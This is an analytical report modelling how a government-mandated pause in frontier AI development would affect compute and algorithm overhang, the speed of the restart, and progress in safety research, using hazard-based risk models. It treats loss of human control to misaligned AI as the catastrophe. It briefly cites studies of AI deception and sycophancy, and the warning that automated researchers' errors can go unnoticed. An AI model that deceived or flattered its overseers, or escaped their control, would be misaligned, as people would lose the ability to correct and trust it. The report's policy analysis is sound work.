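# Modeling a Mandated Pause in AI Development: Hardware Overhang and Safety Catch-Up

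## What a pause is meant to achieve and how it could backfire

A mandated pause in AI development is a period in which a government forbids work that advances the capability of frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Its supporters mainly fear that people will permanently lose control of the AI systems they build. To reduce this risk, researchers train models to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), study what happens inside models (interpretability), and test them for dangerous abilities and behavior. These methods are imperfect, and improving them takes time.

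The case for a pause rests on that last point. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's models will not destroy them. Handing the safety research to AI systems helps a great deal, but it still matters how many months those systems get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the milder case that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

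Under a rule against capability research, however, factories still make chips, builders still open data centers, and engineers still find ways to get more out of the same hardware. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a rule that would let developers use their machines only to serve outside customers. The group expects that even then, companies might stockpile training data for later, and people would keep making models cheaper to run.

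Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A hardware overhang is compute that builds up during a pause without being used for capability research, and that developers can apply to that research as soon as the pause ends. The chips need not sit idle, since a data center can run models for customers throughout the pause and start training a new one the day after it ends. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of slowed AI development, that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a developer's stock of compute grows at that rate during a one-year pause, the developer will have four times as much compute at the end as it had at the start.

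The worry is that development jumps when a pause ends. A developer with four times the compute can move quickly through models that would otherwise have arrived one by one, with time to study each. The AI Futures Project fears a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolves after compute has accumulated for years. It thinks the problem is less pressing for a purely domestic pause, which could last only about a year before China caught up. Carlsmith worries more broadly that the built-up progress could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it. Bostrom (2026) finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many of the cases he models favor a brief pause shortly before full deployment, but he warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good."

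### Pause proposals up to December 2026

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. Later that year *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a conditional scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer and the others would halt the related work until safeguards were in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarizes it, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Such a broad ban would also mean that less hardware and fewer algorithmic improvements accumulate during the pause.

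In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with four options, the first of which is a mandated temporary pause that would include models companies keep for internal use. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until regulators have rules under which training can resume. The version that is easiest to enforce would send all compute to customers, leaving none for safety research. The group writes that requiring safety work during the pause would be desirable, but that regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research.

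A company that chooses to delay its own work, as Anthropic did by postponing a training run for six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), decides what the delay covers and when it ends, while its competitors carry on. Carlsmith calls one common form of this "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. A mandate, by contrast, binds every developer in the country, so a developer that waits no longer loses ground to domestic competitors, though foreign developers remain free to continue.

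As of early December 2026, no government is known to have ordered a pause in frontier AI development. The closest was a US order in June that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, as reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order did not restrict development, and the government lifted it on June 30. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which has passed. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let regulators limit the growth of capabilities and issue emergency halts. Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*.

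People who agree that AI is moving too fast still disagree about pausing it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Much of the dispute depends on how fast safety research works. Lifland does not believe that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If that is right, a short domestic pause cannot make the risk very small.

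### Hazard and the probability of catastrophe

To compare AI development with and without a pause, we need to add up dangers that occur at different times. Gan does this using hazard, a quantity from the study of survival and failure. Hazard is the chance per month, at a given time, that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

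Cumulative hazard, written H, is hazard added up over time. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. Then H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during the year comes out slightly lower, because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for April's hazard to act on. The conversion is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

which for H = 0.12 gives about 11 percent. The formula follows from multiplying survival chances: getting through each short interval has a probability of one minus a small hazard, and the product of many such factors approaches e^(−H).

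The cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe P are nearly equal for small risks, but H is much larger than P for large ones. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. Hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1 a month, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometers an hour for ten minutes. A hazard of 1.2 a month, held for one month, gives a 70 percent probability of catastrophe.

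### State hazard and step hazard

Gan divides the danger into two kinds, following a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger from having a model of a given capability in use. A deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions with every month of use, so state hazard grows with the time spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger from advancing to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, it increases with each unit of capability gained.

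The two respond differently to a change of pace. Let h be the state hazard per month and k the step hazard per unit of capability, and suppose a developer takes t months to gain an amount of capability ΔF. State hazard contributes h × t. Step hazard arrives at a monthly rate of k times the speed of progress, which is ΔF/t, and it does so for t months:

k × (ΔF/t) × t = k × ΔF.

If safety research yields no new knowledge along the path, slower development raises the state part of H, summed over all capability levels, because the developer spends longer at each level. It doesn't change the step part, because the time cancels.

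In an invented example, state hazard is 0.02 a month throughout and the whole advance carries a step hazard of 0.36. A developer who completes the advance in 18 months accumulates 0.36 of each, so the cumulative hazard H is 0.72 and the probability of catastrophe is 51 percent. At half the speed, the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.72, H rises to 1.08, and the probability rises to 66 percent. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, so research done in the extra time would have to remove more than a third of the slower path's cumulative hazard for slowing down to reduce the risk. If it removed half, the probability would fall to 42 percent.

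A pause is the limiting case of slowing development. While it lasts, capability does not advance and step hazard is zero, but the models already in use continue to pose state hazard. If development resumes at its old pace and nobody has learned anything during the pause, the pause has added danger.

The overhang worry looks odd under this accounting, because a faster restart means less time at each later level and therefore less state hazard. The step part does not change as long as it depends only on how far capability moves. A sprint after the pause therefore counts in the pause's favor. It would count against the pause only if a given gain in capability were more dangerous when it happened quickly, for instance because testers had no time to examine one model before the next arrived. Gan acknowledges that the hazard model leaves this out.

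### The reference scenario

Gan illustrates the model with a numerical scenario covering the takeoff period, which the AI Futures Project defines as the stretch from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first milestone matters because much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that can do it speeds up the development of its successors. In August 2026, the group's members gave median forecasts for reaching that milestone that ranged from 2027 to 2030. On the "full speed" path, with no pause or other limit, a developer devotes half of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

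| Input at full speed | Value | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | doubles every 6 months | Gan |
| Effect of compute on research | speed doubles when research compute quadruples | Gan |
| Effect of better models on research | ten times faster at the end, for the same compute | Gan |
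| Kind of hazard | half state, half step | Gan |
| Timing of hazard | three quarters in the last 3 months | Gan |

With these inputs, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and about 3 months to cover the second. Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, which alone makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and improvements in the models multiply that by ten, for a total of about 28. The monthly hazard rises with capability, from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 at the end. The steepness of this rise is Gan's assumption, and it matters a great deal for a pause, because pausing adds little risk with the early models and a lot with the late ones. The model also includes no risk after the takeoff period ends. This amounts to assuming that the danger is then over, perhaps because a highly capable AI still under human control can help align its successors.

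All of these figures rest on judgments or assumptions rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan says the scenario's numbers show what those judgments imply, and calls the growth and research parameters illustrative.

Other forecasters put the risk far lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent probability of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The Samotsvety figure covers every course that AI development might take this century, while the scenario covers one 18-month sprint, so the two are not quite comparable. Still, a 25 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of only 0.29, about a fifth of the scenario's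 1.386, and a 5 percent probability corresponds to 0.05, less than a twentieth.

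## Estimating how much builds up during a pause and how fast development resumes

To model a pause, we first have to specify what it forbids, because anything it still allows can continue to build up. Depending on the rules, the supply of chips may grow while developers improve their training algorithms and build tools around existing models, such as software that lets a model search the web, run code or split a long task into steps.

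The narrowest rule stops only large training runs. Under such a rule, companies keep receiving chips and building tools, and researchers keep testing algorithms in smaller experiments. A reader commenting on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, guessed that such a pause would leave 90 percent of the overhang problem in place.

Regulators would also have to define "large". They could limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) notes that runs above 10^26 operations are much easier to monitor than runs above 10^20. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level would have missed them, including some that advanced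 the frontier.

A broader rule stops all capability research, whatever the size of the experiment. Gan's reference scenario uses this version, with capability standing still during a pause while compute keeps doubling. Work on algorithms should mostly stop, but companies would still make their models cheaper to run, and some of those savings may carry over to training. Hobbyists who want models to run fast on their own machines do similar work, and regulators would struggle to stop them. Tools would also keep improving, since companies sell them as products.

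The broadest rule also covers chip production, so the stock of compute levels off once manufacturers have delivered the chips already in production. Another reader of the LessWrong essay would restrict chip factories instead of training runs, arguing that nobody can make up a five-year delay in opening a large factory the way programmers can make up lost time. But a rule on chips alone would still let developers improve algorithms and tools on the hardware they already own.

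### How much builds up

For compute, we can use the reference scenario's doubling every six months. For algorithms, we need a measure of efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to train a model of the same capability after an improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

Ho and colleagues first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks. Within families of models that share the same training methods but differ in compute, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by 1. Frontier models improved by 0.297 points a year more than their growth in compute can explain, and Ho and colleagues credit this surplus to better algorithms. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would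 have to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

If both trends continue through a pause and the gains multiply, effective compute grows as follows.

| Length of pause | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 6 times | 24 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 216 times | about 14,000 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | about 7,800 times | about 8 million times |

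The figures for algorithms are very uncertain. The 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates for single families run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. Over three years, that range compounds to between no gain and a 125,000-fold gain. The top of the range comes from the Llama 3.1 family, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it. That family implies a gain of about twentyfold a year, compared with four- or fivefold for the other two.

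The choice of models also affects the much higher rate estimated in a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A reader objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later developers can match such a model with much less compute without having advanced the best algorithms by much.

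Even if the sixfold rate were exact, the last column would overstate the overhang. The rate comes from years when developers' compute grew every year, letting them test ideas at ever larger scale. They could not do that during a pause, and some improvements are only useful in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

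*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives two real cases. One is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. The other is a mistake in how developers set up their training runs, which they corrected only in 2022, perhaps because it made little difference until the runs became huge. Researchers restricted to small experiments would probably miss some ideas of this kind. The ideas they already had would help more once large runs resumed, so some of the gain would come at the restart instead of during the pause.

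In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that some algorithmic innovations took large amounts of compute, so limits on compute may slow that part of the research.

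A modeler can allow for this by letting algorithms improve at a fraction of their normal rate during the pause. At half the rate, efficiency is multiplied each year by the square root of 6, or about 2.4. Over three years, with 64 times the compute, effective compute grows by a factor of about 940, compared with 14,000 in the table. If algorithms do not improve at all, it grows by a factor of 64.

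A pause could instead speed up algorithmic progress if staff who used to run large training jobs moved to work on algorithms. Stein-Perlman doubts this, because researchers do not switch so easily between the two and a company that could have made much faster algorithmic progress would probably have done so already.

Algorithms now seem to be the larger source of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. McCandlish likewise says in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that with better training methods, a model can reach a higher level with the same compute or less. If algorithms are the larger source, a pause that actually stopped research on them would hold back most of the usual progress, and the extra chips accumulated during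 the pause would make up for only part of it at the restart. But Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that better algorithms come out of large experiments.

### Whether the chips keep coming

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate regardless of the rule, and lists this among the model's limitations. The assumption is reasonable for a short pause, because most of the hardware that arrives in a given year was ordered earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a company buying tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year for them. Its estimates for construction were one to two years for an ordinary data center and two to three for a very large one or the power plant to run it. It put the time manufacturers need at about two years to substantially upgrade a chip factory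 and four to five to build an advanced one from scratch.

During a one-year pause, companies would mostly finish building what they had already started, but during a five-year pause they would make nearly all of the relevant decisions after the rule took effect, and they might well decide to build less.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* responds to people who thought that overhang could make a pause worse than useless. Its main argument is that demand from AI companies supports chip research, chip factories, data centers, and AI research, and draws people into the field, so a pause would weaken all of these at once. If a pause held back only one of them, the others could keep building up and produce a jump later, but less builds up if they all slow down. One defender of this argument, which appeared after a severe shortage of AI chips, added that if manufacturers were cautious about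 expanding in a boom, they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

One critic in the comments pointed out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also sells graphics cards, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising during a pause. Another thought that a pause would deter people from AI careers only if it lasted at least five years and people worldwide expected it to continue. A third argued that hardware is limited mainly by supply chains and expertise, and less by demand.

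The first critic also estimated the build-up over a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Algorithms would improve at least as fast, bringing the combined gain to 4,096 times. If companies' willingness to spend also doubled every year, the largest training run after the pause would be about 32,000 times as large as the largest before it.

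This estimate is too high. The factor of four comes from two Nvidia graphics cards released in 2020 and 2022, so three years would bring one or two new generations. At one generation every two years, hardware would improve eightfold over the pause. The estimate also multiplies the hardware gain by algorithmic progress at its full rate, and it includes growth in training budgets during years when nobody is allowed to do training runs. The essay's author asked the critic whether budgets would keep growing through a ten-year pause.

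How far demand for chips would fall depends on who uses them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15 percent. Much of the rest goes to uses such as cloud services and recommender systems, which a pause would not restrict.

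Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. If other frontier developers are similar, work that no customer pays for uses between a quarter and a third of the world's AI compute. A ban on capability research could eliminate much of that demand.

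Customers might use some of the computing capacity that a pause frees up. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, Gan reports. Still, AI companies buy much of their new hardware for future models, so new orders would probably fall by more than current use. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the overhang as a reason for moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*

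The scenario's growth rate may also be too high. Gan bases it on the compute used in training runs, which can grow faster than a developer's total stock of compute if the developer devotes a larger share of its chips to training. OpenAI's stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its spending. At that rate it would grow 11-fold in three years and 52-fold in five, far below the 64-fold and 1,024-fold growth in the table. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the spending estimates don't account for a dollar buying more compute over time.

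Epoch AI also expects growth to slow even without a pause, since each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Exceptions include the Colossus data center, which xAI completed in 122 days. A modeler can assume that growth will not slow during a pause of about a year, but should test a slower rate for a much longer pause.

### From the old pace to the old trend

The effect of a pause depends on both how much builds up and how quickly developers can turn it into more capable models. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple possibilities for what happens after the pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old pace, so a one-year pause delays all later progress by one year. In the second, developers quickly reach the level they would have reached without a pause, so the delay disappears.

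Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere in between, and suggests finding out where by imagining a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most and a developer can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the developer also needs what researchers learned in the meantime. One reason to think this learning matters is that a run of 10^28 operations should go better for a team that completed one of 10^27 a year earlier.

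AI progress also drives further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and data, and by providing tools that speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so a full return to the old trend is less likely than one would expect from the growth of compute alone.

We can calculate an intermediate case from Gan's model. In the reference scenario, research speed doubles when research compute quadruples. Compute quadruples every year, so the research speed that hardware allows doubles every year. We call this speed "research capacity" and set it to 1 at the start of the takeoff period. After t months it is e^(γt), where γ = (ln 2)/12.

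Getting from the start of the takeoff period to its end takes a fixed amount of research capacity, added up over the months. Better models make each unit of capacity go further, but at any given level of capability they help equally with or without a pause, so the total stays the same. At full speed the takeoff period lasts T = 18 months, and the total is

(e^(γT) − 1)/γ.

This comes to about 31.7 months of work at the initial capacity. The developer finishes it in 18 months because capacity keeps rising.

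Now suppose that the developer pauses for δ months at the start, while compute keeps growing. Research begins in month δ and ends D months later than it would have at full speed. It still has to add up to the same total:

(e^(γ(T+D)) − e^(γδ))/γ = (e^(γT) − 1)/γ.

Multiplying by γ and rearranging gives e^(γ(T+D)) = e^(γT) + e^(γδ) − 1. If we divide by e^(γT) and take logarithms, we get

D = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γδ) − 1)e^(−γT)].

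For a 12-month pause, e^(γδ) is 2, e^(γT) is 2.83 and 1/γ is 17.3 months. The delay is 17.3 × ln(1 + 1/2.83), or 5.2 months. The delay is shorter than the pause because the developer restarts with twice the research capacity and completes the whole takeoff period in 11.2 months instead of 18.

The delay shrinks as development continues after the restart. The first new models arrive 12 months late, those at the halfway point about 6 months late, and the final ones 5.2 months late. A later pause leaves less time to catch up, so if the same 12-month pause begins in month 12, takeoff ends 9.3 months late. If the takeoff period is 36 months instead, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only 2 months.

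The effect becomes extreme for long pauses. The next table shows the formula's results for longer pauses at the start of the takeoff period. It also shows the results when compute grows 2.2-fold a year and the full-speed takeoff period is still 18 months.

| Length of pause | Delay to the end of the takeoff period | Takeoff period after the restart | The same, with compute growing 2.2-fold a year |
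|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.2 months | 11.2 months | 13.2 months |
| 3 years | 21.6 months | 3.6 months | 6.7 months |
| 5 years | 43.0 months | 1.0 month | 3.2 months |

We should not take the shortest of these times literally. The formula lets research speed up without limit as compute grows, but some steps take time however many chips a developer has. Epoch AI's illustrative two-month training run is already twice as long as the takeoff period in the bottom row. Researchers also have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that because so many steps have to follow one another, developers may need nearly as long to work through much of an overhang as they would have needed without a pause. A more realistic model would set a minimum time for each new generation of models.

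Stein-Perlman's two simple answers are the limits of this calculation. If compute doesn't grow during the pause, the developer restarts with the capacity it had before, and the delay equals the length of the pause. At the other limit, the developer returns to the old trend, which would require doing a year's missed research almost instantly. Gan's developer cannot do this because it still has to do all the research it skipped, although with better hardware.

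Adding the sixfold annual gain from algorithms to this calculation would count it twice, because Gan's model already treats better algorithms as part of what capability research produces, and the pause stops that research. If the gain were treated as extra compute, the developer would have 24 times its initial effective compute after a one-year pause and would do research 4.9 times as fast. The takeoff period would then end half a month sooner than if nobody had paused, because the paused developer would get improvements without doing the research that the full-speed developer had to do. If a rule does allow research on algorithms, it is better to model capability as rising slowly during the pause.

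All of this assumes that the rule ends suddenly and completely. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen: the rule expires and nobody renews it, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it out of fear of a rival's progress. A government that planned for the rule's end could instead raise the permitted size of training runs step by step, so developers would use up the overhang gradually.

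### Overhangs in other technologies

If unused inputs usually led to a burst of progress after a pause, the history of technology should contain examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) searched two collections for them. One has 21 case studies of progress in particular technologies, and the other has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, and the later growth came from better inputs.

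The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend before another pause began. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suspects that in a more important field, somebody would have used a jet engine sooner.

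Other graphs resembled an overhang but had technical causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and then it caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts, whenever physicists replaced a design that had reached its limits. Prohibition in the United States seemed a more promising example, because it banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

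Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if the pause ended at all, and offers three explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines later replaced the ban. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. And when the banned technology is a major market for its own inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

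The survey is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of graphs. A technology can show an overhang only if something external halts it, its inputs keep improving during the halt, and the obstacle is later removed. Hardly any of the cases meet all three conditions. Land speed records do, and they show a burst of progress. Prohibition probably does too, but the lack of cost data limits what can be concluded from it. The survey is therefore good evidence that such pauses are rare, but much weaker evidence of what happens after one.

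A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a different objection. Many technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up during a pause. But the bottleneck in AI might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not governments pause frontier development. AI would then be more like the land speed record, which relied on engines that improved because air forces and airlines wanted them.

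The comparison is imperfect because, as Heninger points out, record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for the graphics chips it runs on and the only market for some specialized chips. If better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, as Kaplan says, then research on the technology itself matters a great deal in AI too. Some burst of progress after a pause still seems likely, because the chips would be available and developers would want to use them, but we can't tell from history how large it would be.

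### Pausing software while hardware keeps growing

A pause can also raise the top speed that development later reaches. The core of Gan's takeoff model is the assumption that the pace of progress equals how much current models help with research multiplied by the research capacity that hardware allows. Under this assumption, a pause on software alone holds the first factor fixed while the second keeps growing. When developers later reach any given level of capability, their models help as much as they would have without a pause, but they have more hardware, so they pass through that level faster.

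Progress is fastest at the end of the takeoff period, when both factors are at their highest. Without a pause, the developer in the reference scenario then covers about a third of the whole range of capability each month. With a 12-month pause at the start, it reaches the same point 5.2 months later, when research capacity has grown by another 35 percent, and it covers nearly half of the range each month. The top speed is 3.5 times as high after a three-year pause as it would have been without one, and 12 times as high after a five-year pause, unless the minimum times for training and experiments limit it.

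Limiting hardware has the opposite effect. If the stock of compute stops growing for the first 12 months while capability research continues on existing chips, hardware is a year behind when growth resumes and stays behind. The table compares this with pausing research alone and pausing both research and hardware growth, using the same equation and the same 18-month full-speed path.

| What stops for the first 12 months | Delay to the end of the takeoff period | Top speed compared with full speed |
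|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 5.2 months | 35 percent higher |
| Growth of compute | 7.1 months | 24 percent lower |
| Both | 12 months | the same |

In this model, pausing new hardware for a year delays the end of the takeoff period more than pausing research for a year does, and development never becomes as fast. This is because research achieves little in the early months, when capacity is lowest, while losing a year of hardware growth slows everything that follows.

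Closing chip factories would not immediately freeze the stock of compute. Manufacturers would still deliver nearly finished chips, and builders would keep connecting chips that had not yet been installed in a data center. To get the result in the second row, a government would have to restrict the installation of new chips as well as their production, or act well before the takeoff period began.

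## Estimating how much safety research gains from the time

Chips can accumulate during a pause, and so can safety knowledge, the stock of methods that lower the danger of a model of a given capability. Gan writes this stock as S and multiplies all later hazard, both state and step, by e^(−S). Each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard. S starts at zero when the takeoff period begins, so it covers only what researchers learn from then on.

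The stock grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s).

Safety productivity, σ, is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds when it gets its normal share of compute. The learning multiplier y(s) adjusts this rate for the share s that the research actually gets.

In this equation, each halving of the hazard takes as long as the one before, and the hazard can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Real research may stop reducing it at some higher level. If 40 percent of the hazard came from a kind of failure that no available method affects, perfect work on everything else would cut the hazard by only 60 percent. S could then never exceed ln 2.5, or about 0.92, whereas Gan's model has no such limit.

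### What extra compute buys

In the reference scenario, where safety's normal share of compute is 5 percent, the learning multiplier is

y = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05).

The first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying the models its customers use. The second part needs compute and doubles when safety's share quadruples. The last column of the table uses Gan's fitted productivity, under which a month of normal safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard.

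| Use of compute during the pause | Safety share | Learning multiplier | Months to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| Safety keeps its normal share | 5 percent | 1 | 8.0 |
| Capability compute moves to safety | 55 percent | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| All to safety | 100 percent | 2.74 | 2.9 |

In Gan's model, giving safety research 20 times its normal share of compute makes learning less than three times as fast, because half of normal learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half grows with its square root. Gan assumes the square root instead of estimating it, but diminishing returns are plausible. A team with few chips runs its most informative experiments first, so additional chips go to less informative ones. People also need time to think of each experiment and interpret the result.

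The multiplier is sensitive to these assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | All to customers | Capability compute to safety | All to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario | 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.74 |
| All learning needs compute | 0 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| Three quarters of learning needs no compute | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| Compute helps less (exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
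| Compute helps in full proportion (exponent of 1) | 0.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

If all compute goes to serving customers during a pause, developers may learn nothing about safety or nearly as much as usual, depending on how informative it is to observe models in use. If they learn nothing, the pause only adds danger.

Gan also makes learning depend on safety's share of compute, regardless of the total. But total compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so a constant share is four times as much compute at the end as at the start. If the part of learning that uses compute scaled with the amount instead, the multiplier for redirected capability compute would rise from 2.16 to 3.8 over the year and average about 2.9. Safety research would then benefit from the hardware built up during the pause before capability development resumed.

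### AI systems as safety researchers

If researchers' time limits safety work, AI systems could change how much safety research gains from more compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one an alignment failure to reduce, such as deception, flattery of the user (sycophancy), or compliance with prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores on safety benchmarks, and tried again over many rounds.

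For all ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the problem while largely preserving the target model's general ability. The gains also appeared on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that started from nothing.

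We cannot infer from this result how many times faster AI makes safety research. Each human contributed what Chen and colleagues call a one-shot idea, while the agents could improve theirs over repeated rounds. The task also favors automation because a benchmark can score every attempt. Chen and colleagues contrast it with work that people cannot easily check, such as supervising models on tasks beyond human ability or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may miss their errors.

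For failures that a benchmark captures, though, the experiment suggests that chips can replace much of researchers' time. Extra compute would then help more than the square root implies, and the last row of the table above would be closer to the truth. For failures that people cannot yet measure, researchers still have to decide what counts as success, so the lower rows with weak returns remain plausible.

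### Whether research needs stronger models

One opponent of a pause argued in 2023 that it would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, watch what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which this critic thought they could already align fairly well, leaving them little to correct.

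The critic cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. With no broadly capable model to study, alignment researchers wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the theoretical work, later said its efforts had failed. Progress came once researchers had capable language models, which they made helpful and mostly harmless by training them on human ratings of their answers. The critic expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which speculation would go untested.

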